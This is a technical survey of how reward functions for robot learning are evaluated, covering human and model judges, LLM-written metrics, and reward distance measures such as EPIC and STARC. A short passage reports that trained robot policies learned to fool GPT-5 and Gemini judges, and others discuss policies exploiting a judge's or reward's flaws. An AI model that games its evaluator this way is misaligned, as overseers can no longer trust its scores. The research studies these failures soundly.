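The third option is to report each measure separately, without a total, as RoboEval does. Such a profile is enough for choosing a reward function if one candidate is at least as good as the others on every measure that matters, since it then wins with any weights. This happens less often as the number of measures grows. If two policies were equally good overall and the measures were unrelated, one of them would win on all of three measures a quarter of the time, but on all of fourteen only about once in 8,000 comparisons. A profile is also enough when a person is choosing between a few finalists and can say why one measure matters more than another, or when the aim is to find out what to fix, as with the average speeds and heights in GPT-4's feedback.

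An automated search must rank its candidates in a single order. EUREKA has to pick one of 16 candidates in every round, with no one to weigh jerk against collisions. A fixed pass mark and a statistical test also need one number per run. In these cases a designer can search for the highest success rate or progress score within hard limits on harm, then compare the profiles of the last few candidates by eye. The designer should fix the limits and weights before seeing the results, because someone who has seen the three delivery policies can choose weights that make any of them win.

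## Can people or AI models judge behaviour that no formula captures?

Graded measures and success conditions both need a formula for every quality that matters. Most people can see whether a car is driving sensibly or a robot dog is trotting, but few could write down how they tell. Some researchers therefore have people, or AI models that can process video, judge a policy's behaviour.

### The chicken-and-egg dilemma

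Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025) object in *REvolve* to EUREKA's reliance on a fitness function. They say a designer who could write a good fitness function could arguably write a good reward just as easily, and they call this a chicken-and-egg dilemma.

The objection is too strong for tasks with a clear end state, because a fitness function only has to rank trained policies, while a reward also has to guide a policy that can't do anything yet. For example, it is easy to test whether a ball is in a hole, but GPT-4's first reward for that task led to a success rate of 0%.

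The objection is more convincing for driving. Hazra and colleagues' fitness function for a simulated car averages scores for speed and for staying on the planned route, with a penalty for collisions. In one test with heavy traffic, a policy trained on their best reward scored 0.68 and a human driver scored 0.75. But the policy lasted only 135 of 1,000 steps on average, while the human drove all 1,000. A person watching both would probably have rated them further apart.

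### Human comparisons as fitness

REvolve uses human judgement in place of a formula. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, and a learning algorithm trains a policy on each. Evaluators watch pairs of videos, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better one or declare a tie. They also tick boxes for what was good and what needs work.

The Elo system, familiar from chess, turns these choices into fitness scores. If rewards A and B have ratings a and b, A's expected result against B is

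E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

After the comparison, A's rating changes by 32 × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Every reward starts at 1,500. A reward rated 1,600 has an expected result of 0.64 against one rated 1,500, so it gains about 12 points for a win and drops about 20 for a loss.

GPT-4 then writes 16 new rewards, either by changing one term of an existing reward or by combining terms from two. Highly rated rewards are more likely to be used as parents, and GPT-4 is given the evaluators' comments on them. EUREKA builds only on the best candidate of each round, but REvolve keeps 13 groups of rewards and adds a new reward to a group if its rating is at least the group's average. The search lasts seven generations.

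This takes relatively little human time. Ten people each judged 20 pairs per generation, which is about four hours of video. Training the 16 driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors.

For the final comparison, Hazra and colleagues recruited new evaluators who had taken no part in the search. They also ran versions of REvolve and EUREKA with and without human judges:

| Source of the policy | Driving | Humanoid running | Robot hand opening a door |
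|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1,586 | – | – |
| REvolve, human judges | 1,575 | 1,586 | 1,594 |
| REvolve, formula | 1,529 | 1,514 | 1,524 |
| EUREKA, human judges | 1,499 | 1,557 | 1,522 |
| EUREKA, formula | 1,411 | 1,434 | 1,443 |
| Expert's reward | 1,397 | 1,407 | 1,415 |

In driving, the human-judged version of REvolve was rated 46 Elo points above the other version, which means that people would prefer it about 57% of the time. They would prefer it to the expert's reward about 74% of the time. Elo ratings stay near their starting value when there are few comparisons, so the real preferences may be stronger.

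The searches with human judges also scored higher on the hand-written fitness functions than the searches that used those functions to select rewards. Some of this advantage probably comes from better advice, because the human judges also told GPT-4 what to fix, whereas the automatic versions supplied only training statistics. Hazra and colleagues ran each search with only two random seeds.

Ma and colleagues had tried a simpler version of this in 2023. A person replaced EUREKA's automatic report, watching a simulated humanoid run and telling GPT-4 in everyday language what to change. GPT-4 wrote one new reward per round. Then 20 students who were not involved in the research watched videos, in random order, of the resulting humanoid and of one trained with EUREKA's best reward for forward speed. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with human comments, although it ran a little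 slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

The study shows that most people can prefer the policy with the lower fitness score. It can't show how often human comments help, because all 20 students judged the same pair of policies.

### When people choose a policy that fails

*ROSETTA* (Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured success and human satisfaction separately. A person watches a robot arm and types a request, such as "Way too fast. Let's slow it down." Language models work out what the request refers to, plan the stages of the task and write a new reward function. After training, the same person picks a favourite from several policies, rates it and makes another request.

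Requests can change the task completely. One person first wanted a ball as far to the right as possible, then wanted the robot to push it with a spinning motion, and finally wanted it to spin on the spot. No success condition written at the start could have covered all three requests, so the language model writes a new one with each reward. The success rate then measures how often the policy meets the model's own interpretation of the request. The *ROSETTA* project page states that the success rate "is not informative about whether the goal matches the preference". *ROSETTA* calls it a measure of *optimisability*, meaning how well a learning algorithm can train a policy on the reward.

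Over 116 requests, the average success rate was 87%, and people were more satisfied than before in 86% of cases. The two figures don't describe the same cases, even though they are almost equal. Only 73% of the policies people chose had a success rate of at least 50%, and only 66% had the highest success rate on offer. If there were three options each time, random choices would match the highest success rate about a third of the time, so the success rate is still some indication of what people want.

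In one case, a person asked the robot to push a ball across the table to a spot next to a bin, without picking it up. The person chose a policy that gave the ball a gentle, ineffective push and had a success rate of 0%. The policies with high success rates picked the ball up and put it down in the right place. It was not clear from the request that the person cared more about the pushing than about the ball's final position.

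Success rates can also stay high while satisfaction falls, as happened when Srivastava and colleagues removed the step that interprets requests. When a request was unclear, the later steps often left the reward nearly unchanged, and the robot could already learn that reward well. A search guided by success rate would have favoured these rewards.

The satisfaction figures may be somewhat inflated because each person rated a policy that they had just picked as the best available. For a robot that serves one person, though, the designer wants to know that person's opinion.

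### Models that watch the robot

Human judges become expensive when a search has hundreds of candidates or runs overnight. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, use a video-language model, which takes video and text as input, to guide the search instead. They define the "behavioral gap" of a reward r for a task T as

Δ(r; T) = E[d(τ, T)]

where τ is a trajectory of the policy trained on r, d(τ, T) is how far that trajectory is from what the user has in mind, and E is the average over trajectories. For example, a robot dog that should trot might pull itself forward with its front legs and drag its hind legs. This gap combines the reward–success gap and the success–intent gap. Nobody can calculate d, because it exists only in the user's judgement, so ROOT relies on a model's descriptions of what looks wrong.

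Like Reward Design Agent, ROOT trains a policy, shows it to a model and revises the reward. Gemini 3.1 Pro watches videos of the policy from several angles and describes how its behaviour differs from the request. ROOT stores each reward in a tree, along with the policy it trained, the measurements and the description of the policy's behaviour. One language model proposes the next change, a second criticises it, and a third decides which earlier reward to revise and how. If a revision makes the results worse, the search can return to an older branch. At the end, ROOT picks the policy whose description best fits the request.

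Sadikoglu and colleagues tested ROOT on seven simulated tasks. A robot dog had to trot, pace and canter; a four-legged "ant" had to crawl sideways like a crab and creep like a spider; and two simpler robots had to hop or run as fast as possible. Three other models rated posture and limb coordination from 1 to 5. ROOT averaged 4.14, compared with 3.56 for the best of five earlier systems. People also compared pairs of videos for the crab, spider and canter tasks, and preferred ROOT's in 51% to 63% of cases.

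The human result is weaker than it looks because the percentages leave out ties, so 30 wins, 20 losses and 50 ties would count as 60%. They also pool comparisons with all the earlier systems, some of which hardly worked. The models rated ROOT's crab at least 0.77 points above every other crab, but people preferred ROOT's policy in at most 63% of comparisons on any task. Either the models' ratings overstated the difference or people paid attention to something else.

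### Where the formula and the judges disagree

Sadikoglu and colleagues also scored each policy with a formula based on the simulator's data. In several cases the two kinds of score conflict:

| Task | Source of the reward | Score by formula | Rating by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trotting | ROOT | 86.8% | 4.67 |
| Trotting | Language2Reward | 9.8% | 4.61 |
| Trotting | LAPP | 0.0% | 3.94 |
| Crawling like a crab | ROOT | 47.7% | 4.44 |
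| Crawling like a crab | Text2Reward | 65.2% | 2.72 |
| Two-legged running | ROOT | 6.99 | 4.33 |
| Two-legged running | LAPP | 3.42 | 4.33 |

Language2Reward has a language model fill in reward templates, and LAPP learns a reward from a language model's preferences. Language2Reward was the earlier system that averaged 3.56, even though its formula-based scores were below 15% on all three of the robot dog's gaits.

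In the running case, the models rated posture and coordination, not speed, so a robot with half the score could look just as good.

The formula deserves more trust for trotting. In a trot, diagonally opposite legs move together, as the instruction explicitly said, and a simulator can measure this better than a model can see it in a video. But a low score doesn't prove that the legs moved wrongly, because the formula multiplies components for survival, speed, leg contact and smoothness. A perfect trot at the wrong speed could score 10% if the speed component were 0.1 and the others were 1. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that model ratings alone can't establish correct coordination.

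For crawling, the models' rating is better supported than the formula's. The formula requires the legs on the same side to move together, which is a guess about how a robot crab should move. The instruction specifies only coordinated movements and a low, stable body. People also preferred ROOT to the pooled alternatives on this task, which supports the models' rating.

Video feedback also seems to help the search. When Sadikoglu and colleagues removed ROOT's access to earlier experiments, its average rating on three tasks fell from 3.98 to 2.80. When they also removed the video descriptions, it fell to 1.84. But the three seeds they report are repeated runs of the same selected policy, not repeated searches, so luck in the search could explain some of these differences.

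### Metrics written by a language model

Another approach keeps the formula but has a language model write it. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, which needs only a description of the robot and the task, so no person has to watch videos or write a fitness function. A language model reasons about what good behaviour would look like, proposes a metric, and writes code that computes it and ranks the candidate reward functions. LEARN-Opt repeats this process three times, producing three "analysers". After each round of training, each analyser votes for a reward function, and the majority wins.

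Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and EUREKA ten times on each of five tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1 nano. EUREKA's searches used human-written metrics. The researchers then trained new policies with four new seeds and scored them with the same human-written metrics:

| Task and metric | Original reward | EUREKA: best, average | LEARN-Opt: best, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole: error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52, 5.02 | 3.40, 5.59 |
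| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34, 0.54 | 0.39, 0.75 |
| Four-legged robot: speed | 7.04 | 7.82, 5.55 | 8.07, 5.30 |
| Humanoid: speed | 5.79 | 5.90, 3.99 | 5.42, 4.46 |
| Opening a cabinet: share of steps open | 0.36 | 0.26, 0.07 | 0.52, 0.15 |

The best of LEARN-Opt's ten runs beat the original reward on every task except the humanoid. The average LEARN-Opt run was worse than the original reward on all five tasks, as was the average EUREKA run.

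The average of the ten runs is a fairer test than the best run for a system that is supposed to work without human metrics, because Cardenoso and Caarls used human metrics to find the best run. A designer without such a metric would have no reliable way to tell which of the ten reward functions was good.

Human metrics helped during the search too. When Cardenoso and Caarls gave them to LEARN-Opt, the average speed of the four-legged robot rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the quadcopter's average distance from its target fell from 0.75 to 0.46. Results on the other tasks changed less, and pole balancing got slightly worse.

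They also compared the analysers' choices with those implied by human metrics on 150 sets of results. Agreement improved with more analysers, up to about three, but fell when each analyser used more metrics.

All five tasks have obvious metrics, such as speed or distance. The experiment therefore shows how well a language model can rediscover a formula that a person could easily have written, but leaves open whether LEARN-Opt could find a formula for a natural gait or considerate driving.

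### How reliable are the judges?

In *RoboJudge*, the most detailed recent test of model judges, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 800 videos of robots and human hands handling objects. Trained annotators rated each video from 1 to 5, once for physical plausibility and once for how well it followed the instruction. The paper then compares these ratings with those of 29 existing model judges.

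GPT-5.5's ratings of physical plausibility had a correlation of only 0.49 with the human ratings and accounted for about a quarter of their variation. Some of the models' errors were basic. GPT-5.5 missed extra hands in one video, another model judged a task complete although the refrigerator door stayed closed, and a third judged a placement successful although the bottle had landed beside its target. Ma, Qi and colleagues then trained a small model to judge such videos. Its ratings had an overall correlation of 0.72 with the human ratings, compared with 0.63 for the best commercial model they tested.

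These videos came from video generators, so they contain faults that no simulator would create, such as vanishing objects. The figures for physical plausibility may therefore be too pessimistic for judging robot policies. The closed door and the misplaced bottle are more worrying because a real policy can fail in the same ways.

*H2R-Bench* (2026) found much better agreement with human scores. Several models answered specific questions about each video, and a program combined their answers into scores. On a sample of 660 videos, the averaged scores correlated with human scores at 0.79 to 0.88 on four separate measures, and at 0.93 when the measures were combined. Averaging reduces the influence of any one model's mistakes, and specific questions leave less room for a vague overall impression.

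Correlations from different tests are hard to compare because they depend on how much the videos differ in quality. If a judge's errors are independent of quality and have standard deviation e, and the true quality has standard deviation q, the correlation between rating and quality is

r = q / √(q² + e²)

With e = 0.5 points and q = 1, the correlation is 0.89. If the candidates are more alike, with q = 0.25, the same judge's correlation falls to 0.45. A judge that does well on a benchmark with both terrible and excellent videos may therefore be of little use late in a search, when all the candidates are decent.

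Human ratings are imperfect too. In *RoboWorM* (2026), two human raters gave exactly the same score for physical realism on 53.6% of about 8,000 items, and they agreed 56.0% of the time on whether different camera views matched. Exact agreement is a strict test, since it treats a 3 and a 4 as a complete disagreement, but one person's rating is still clearly noisy.

How researchers ask the question also matters. In *Grana* (2026), 12 people annotated 100 robot trajectories. Reviewers accepted 76% of the annotations without changes when annotators assigned numerical scores directly, and 96% when annotators marked where each subtask began and ended. Marking subtasks also took less than half as long. Acceptance means that an annotation followed the rules, not that it was right. Still, the result fits REvolve's decision to ask for comparisons rather than scores.

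### The same judge for search and grading

A judge's errors do more damage when a search selects for them. Suppose a search produces 16 policies whose true quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The judge's errors also have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the judge overrates the same kind of behaviour every time. The ratings then have a standard deviation of about 0.71 points. The highest-rated policy will be rated about 1.77 standard deviations, or 1.25 points, above average, but its true quality will be only about 0.62 points above average.

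If the same judge grades the winner again, even on new videos, it will still report an advantage of 1.25 points, because new rollouts remove bad luck but not the judge's consistent mistakes. A second judge whose errors were unrelated to the first's would report 0.62 on average. Two models trained on similar data probably make some of the same mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second judge would report 0.94, which still includes half of the exaggeration.

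Training a policy on a judge's ratings makes it even more likely to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is how Schroeder and colleagues' robots learned to fool GPT-5 and Gemini. ROOT's policies never train directly on Gemini's judgements, because Gemini only describes their behaviour and another model turns the descriptions into code. This makes mistakes harder to exploit, but the search can still favour policies that only look good to Gemini.

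### Checking a judge

Sadikoglu and colleagues grade the final policies with three models other than the one that guides the search, and don't tell them which system produced which policy. They also give the graders facts from the simulator, such as whether the robot fell, which the graders must not contradict. In the human comparisons, the videos have neutral labels and appear in random order.

Agreement between judges is useful but imperfect evidence of their accuracy. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) had three models rate the same robot trajectories and kept the two that agreed best. Their agreement was only moderate, as measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two judges that overlook the same dragging legs will agree about them, so choosing judges by agreement can select for a shared blind spot. Disagreement is more informative because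 it shows that at least one judge is wrong.

Somebody therefore has to compare a sample of the judge's ratings with human ones. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) checked the judge behind its training reward against people's ratings of 50 samples and compared it with eight other models. The paper describes this as a cross-check, not a replacement for human evaluation. The sample should come from the policies the search selected, since those are most likely to exploit the judge's mistakes. It should also include videos the judge rated highly, not only suspected failures.

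Human comparisons need enough votes too. If people prefer one policy in 60% of 50 comparisons, leaving out ties, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%, so there may be no real preference. With 100 comparisons, it runs from about 50% to 70%. These figures assume independent votes. Many votes on the same two videos are weak evidence about the policies' other runs, so each comparison should use new videos.

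### What a judge adds to a formula

A judge's rating is also a proxy for what the designer wants. Its main advantage is that it can reflect faults nobody predicted. A person who watches the humanoid throw its package will object even if the designer never thought to forbid throwing. A judge can also adapt when the request changes, as in ROSETTA, and can notice when several small faults together make a movement look wrong.

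A designer who relies on people or AI models to judge behaviour gives up precision and repeatability. A formula gives the same result every time and can use forces and distances that are invisible on video. A person may change their mind, and a new version of a model may rate the same behaviour differently. An Elo rating also measures a policy only against its rivals, so a policy rated 1,575 usually beats them but might still drive dangerously.

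For most tasks, it therefore makes sense to use formulas for whatever the designer can define and judges for the rest. ROOT follows this rule by instructing its language models to rely on the measured movement when a video description conflicts with it. Judges can also suggest additions to the formulas. For example, someone who has seen a robot dog drag its hind legs might suggest a test for foot contact.

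## Can a reward function be judged without training a policy?

Suppose that a reward function for a self-driving car gives a return of 10 for reaching the destination, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. If a trip ends in a crash with probability p and otherwise succeeds, the expected return of driving is

10(1 − p) − 50p = 10 − 60p

When p is below one in six, this is higher than the return for staying parked. Under this reward, the best policy would set out even if one trip in seven ended in a crash. Few designers would intend that, and a designer can find the problem on paper.

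Muslimani and colleagues use these three returns as an example of a reward that conflicts with what people want. By the same arithmetic, the crash penalty would have to be 99,990 for parking to be the better choice at any crash risk above 1 in 10,000, and rewards that large can destabilise training.

Checking a reward function without training a policy takes minutes, whereas a full search that trains a policy for every candidate can take hundreds of hours. Because the check uses no learning algorithm, a good reward can't fail it because of an unlucky seed or a badly chosen learning rate. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, add that training can be unsafe in settings such as healthcare and driving.

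### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A designer who already trusts one reward function can measure how far a new one is from it. Simply subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because two rewards can differ by a positive factor or by potential-based shaping and still rank all policies identically. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, remove these differences before they compare. Their measure is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first replaces each reward R with a standardised version:

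C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here s and s′ are the states before and after action a. The capital letters A, S and S′ stand for randomly drawn actions and states, and E is the average over them. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers the reward for every move out of s by Φ(s), so subtracting the average reward for leaving s cancels the Φ(s) term. The term with γR(s′, A, S′) cancels the potential of the next state in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

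EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of moves, the *coverage distribution*, and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

For example, suppose a robot is either at its charging station or away from it, and γ is 0.5. Reward A gives 1 for each step that ends at the station and 0 for any other step. Reward B doubles Reward A and adds shaping with a potential of 4 at the station and 0 elsewhere.

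| Move | A | B | A, standardised | B, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay away | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Go to the station | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Leave the station | 0 | −4 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Stay at the station | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Once standardised, B is exactly twice A, so the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0, even though the two rewards look quite different. Staying at the station has a reward of 1 per step under A and 0 under B, and leaving has a reward of 0 under A and −4 under B. For a robot that starts away from the station, the returns under B are also twice those under A. Going there and staying has a return of 2 under A and 4 under B, and going back and forth for ever has a return of 1.33 under A and 2.67 under B.

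Comparing rewards directly can also reveal faults that no test run shows. Suppose a user likes outcome X best, then Y, then Z, but the reward ranks them X, Z, Y. A policy trained on this reward goes to X and looks perfect. If X later becomes unreachable, the same reward leads to Z, the worst outcome. Gleave and colleagues also describe two rewards for a small grid with a cliff along one edge, which have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds but different ones if the agent sometimes slips. The EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.27, so the difference can be detected without testing in an environment where the agent slips.

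### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove a limit on regret for worlds with finitely many states and actions. If a policy is optimal for reward B, its return under reward A falls short of the best possible return by at most

16K × ‖A‖ × D / (1 − γ)

where ‖A‖ is the typical size of A's rewards. K is 1 at best, and it grows if the optimal policies often make moves that are rare in the sample. As D shrinks to zero, so does the regret, even in an environment where nobody has tested either reward.

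The limit is very loose for realistic distances. If every reward under A is 1 or −1, no policy can lose more than 2/(1 − γ) anyway, so the formula gives a tighter limit only when D is below 1/(8K). That threshold is 0.125 with perfect coverage (K = 1). In a world with nine states and five actions, K can be as high as 405 for a uniform sample, in which case D must be below about 0.0003.

The experiments are more encouraging. Gleave and colleagues learned several rewards for a maze in which a point has to get around a wall, and measured each reward's distance from the true reward using random moves. They then trained new policies on the learned rewards, both in the original maze and in one with the wall in a different place. The returns below use the true reward, and higher is better:

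| Source of the reward | EPIC distance | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Examples of the true reward | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences between trajectories | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Demonstrations, reward for states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Demonstrations, reward for states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The distance clearly separates the good rewards from the bad ones, although four learned rewards in one maze are too few to show how well it ranks rewards of similar quality.

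Rollouts can also be misleading, as they were for the two rewards learned from demonstrations. The learning method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, trains a policy alongside the reward. In the original maze, these policies had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as the policy trained on the true reward. Anyone who judged the rewards by these policies would have accepted both, because only policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards failed.

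### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) prove in *STARC* that a small EPIC distance doesn't guarantee that regret will be small relative to the difference between the best and worst policies. Regret can be large when the sample used to compute the distance includes impossible moves. Suppose two reward functions both give 1,000 for teleporting across a room, which no robot can do, and give opposite rewards for every real move. They will correlate almost perfectly on a sample that includes teleporting, but the best policy for one is the worst for the other.

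STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that take the environment's dynamics into account. One version standardises a reward as

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is now a state that action a can actually lead to, and V is the expected return of some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. Subtracting V removes shaping. Averaging over S′ removes differences that can't affect any decision. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 2 and 0 for the two outcomes rank policies in the same way as a reward of 1 for both. The distance is then

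d(R₁, R₂) = m(c(R₁)/n(c(R₁)), c(R₂)/n(c(R₂)))

where n measures the size of a standardised reward and m is an ordinary distance.

A STARC distance is zero if and only if the two rewards rank all policies identically. It also limits regret from above. If policy π₂ does at least as well as π₁ under R₂, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

where J₁ is the expected return under R₁ and U is a constant for that environment. This covers any two policies, whereas Gleave and colleagues' theorem is about optimal ones, which training may never find.

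The distance also gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. For any two rewards at distance d, some change of policy keeps the return under R₂ at least as high but lowers the return under R₁ by at least a fixed multiple of d, again relative to the full range. A large distance therefore means that a harmful change exists, but training may not make it. Skalse and colleagues also prove that any other distance with both the upper and lower bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

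They tested 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random worlds. The correlation with regret was 0.856 for this version of STARC and 0.778 for EPIC. With a different choice of n and m, the correlation for EPIC's standardised rewards fell to 0.052.

On a simulated two-jointed arm, STARC ranked four variants of the true reward correctly. But it gave a distance of 0.90 to a variant that differed only by shaping, whose true distance was 0. It gave 1.38 to a random reward and 1.71 to the negative of the true reward. Skalse and colleagues attribute the inflated values to sampling noise, which always adds to the distance. In tasks like this, a designer can use the distance to rank candidates but not to decide whether one is close enough.

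EPIC still has one advantage over STARC: a designer can apply it before knowing where the robot will work, because its standardisation doesn't use the environment's dynamics. A STARC distance has to be recalculated if those dynamics change, for example when the wall moves.

### When most moves are missing from the data

EPIC's formulas average over moves between all pairs of states, and real data contain few of these moves. For example, a 10-by-10 grid has 10,000 ordered pairs of cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves.

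Nyanhongo and colleagues measured how missing moves affect EPIC's approximation in a world with eight states. In each of 1,000 trials, they added random shaping to a constant reward and standardised the reward for one move. The result should have been the same every time, and with complete data it was. With about 33% of the moves missing, the results had a standard deviation of 2.84, and with 77% missing it was 7.36. The approximation divides by the full number of moves even when some are missing, which distorts the averages and leaves some of the shaping in place.

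Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), averages over states that actually follow one another in the data. This alone would leave some shaping behind, so they add four terms to the formula to cancel it. In domains from grid worlds to the strategy game StarCraft II, SRRD was better than EPIC at recognising which learned rewards came from the same agent. This is useful for analysing behaviour, but it is a somewhat different task from predicting whether a reward will train a good policy.

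SRRD also takes more computation than EPIC. Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of their comparison because estimating V can take about as much computation as training a policy with some methods, and these measures are meant to avoid that training.

### The missing reference

EPIC, STARC and SRRD all measure how far a reward function is from a reference reward. On a benchmark, the true reward can serve as that reference. The designer of a new task doesn't have the true reward, and could train on it if they did.

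Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways around this. Researchers could learn a reference reward from a large amount of human data and compare it with rewards learned from less data. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the reference is within 0.05 of the true reward and a candidate is within 0.10 of the reference, the candidate is within 0.15 of the true reward. Or they could learn several rewards by different methods and look for a cluster, on the assumption that methods rarely agree by accident. However, methods that use the same flawed data could make the same mistake.

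A success condition can sometimes serve as the reference, such as a reward of 1 when the ball drops into the hole. The distance then measures how far a dense reward departs from the success condition, but it doesn't account for anything the condition leaves out. An existing human-written reward can also serve as the reference, but this is risky because a large distance from a bad reference is no reason to reject a candidate. EUREKA's best reward for opening a cabinet, for example, correlated negatively with a human reward that barely worked.

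### Asking a person to rank trajectories

Muslimani and colleagues replace the reference reward with a person's preferences. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares how a person ranks a set of trajectories with how the reward ranks them by return. It is a version of Kendall's rank correlation that allows for ties:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's ranking, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's. The coefficient again ranges from −1 to 1.

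The items can also be gambles between trajectories, which matters for the self-driving car:

| Outcome | Return | Rank by return | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe arrival | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% chance of arrival, 10% chance of a crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four outcomes make six pairs. The rankings agree on five and differ on one, the choice between the gamble and staying parked. With no ties, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/√(6 × 6), or 0.67.

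Using the success condition as the reward would do worse. If arrival is worth 1 and everything else 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, while parking and crashing tie at 0. This reward orders four pairs as the person does, reverses one and ties one, which gives a coefficient of 3/√30, or 0.55. A success rate has the same fault because it counts parking and crashing as equal failures.

The choice of items determines what the coefficient can detect. Without the gamble on the list, the original reward would score a perfect 1. If the penalty for a crash were 100, the score would be 1 even with the gamble included, although driving would still have the higher return whenever the risk of a crash was below one in eleven.

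Returns depend on the discount factor, so the coefficient depends on both the reward function and the discount factor. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient in endless runs if the compared trajectories have the same starting conditions. If they start in different places, shaping can change which one has the higher return.

### Does the coefficient help designers?

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty, the grid world with food and water. Everyone saw a ranking of 12 trajectories, supposedly from a domain expert. In some rounds they also saw each reward's coefficient, with or without a chart of where the rankings differed.

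With only the rewards and the ranking, participants picked the better reward 65% of the time. Adding the coefficient raised this to 93%, and adding the chart as well raised it to 95%. The abstract gives the improvement as 41%, slightly less than these rounded averages imply. Participants also found the task less demanding. They seemed to work faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the timing did not include the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

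The researchers trained policies with three algorithms and 18 combinations of settings for each, so that one unusual learning context could not determine which reward was better. But the same task metric produced the "expert" ranking and determined the better reward. The study therefore shows that people can use the coefficient to find a reward that fits a known metric. It doesn't test whether a real expert's ranking is good enough.

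In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a study closer to real reward design. Another 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad. One of the researchers had chosen the better landing in each of 148 pairs of video clips. Five participants saw the returns their current weights gave the clips, and the other six also saw the coefficient.

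Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of runs for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the other group. This difference is large but very uncertain. The 20% and its standard error are consistent with one participant's reward working every time and the other four never working. In that case, a second participant with a reward that always worked would have doubled the average.

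Tuning by hand was also tedious. Participants with the coefficient changed the weights 44 times on average, and those without it 50 times. Muslimani and colleagues therefore had a program learn the reward by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient, Soft-TAC:

average of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

Here G₁ and G₂ are the returns of two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if they prefer the second. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. A small change in the reward usually leaves the original coefficient unchanged, so an algorithm can't use it to work out how to adjust the reward. The same change nearly always alters the smooth version a little. A pair that the reward gets badly wrong counts as about −1 however large the error, so a few mistaken preferences can't dominate. With cross-entropy, the usual loss function, the penalty keeps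 growing with the error.

That difference affected lap times in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the program learned how much weight to give to progress along the track. Soft-TAC produced a weight of 7.0 and fastest laps that averaged 271 seconds, while cross-entropy produced a weight of 0.5 and an average of 278 seconds. The game's default reward, with a weight of 1.0, led to 276 seconds.

In Lunar Lander, policies trained on Soft-TAC's rewards had a landing rate of 70%, compared with 50% for cross-entropy's rewards and 100% for the standard reward. With ten seeds each, the difference between Soft-TAC and cross-entropy was not significant. On a hopping robot, policies trained on Soft-TAC's rewards had an average return of 1,011, compared with 2,540 for those trained on the true reward. A reward can evidently agree with a person's choices between existing trajectories and still train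 a worse policy than the true reward does.

### Why a good score can mislead

A reward function can agree with the true one on typical behaviour and still produce bad behaviour when optimised, as when the trained cars blocked the on-ramps. Skalse and colleagues warn that testing a learned reward on held-out data can miss this problem, because optimising the reward changes the situations the policy encounters.

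Suppose a reward function is correct except in one situation, where it gives 10 instead of 0, and this situation makes up 1 in 10,000 steps of the test data. The average error is only 0.001 per step. But a policy that reaches the situation and stays there receives 10 per step, while one that does the task properly might receive 1.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to demonstrate the problem. In their maze, it equals the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on random moves and 0.00005 on an expert's moves. Both distances are smaller than any learned reward in the table above had on random moves. Yet policies trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, about as low as for policies trained on the worst of those rewards. The distance rose to 0.40 on a mixture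 of random and expert moves, which more often got past the wall and then strayed from the goal.

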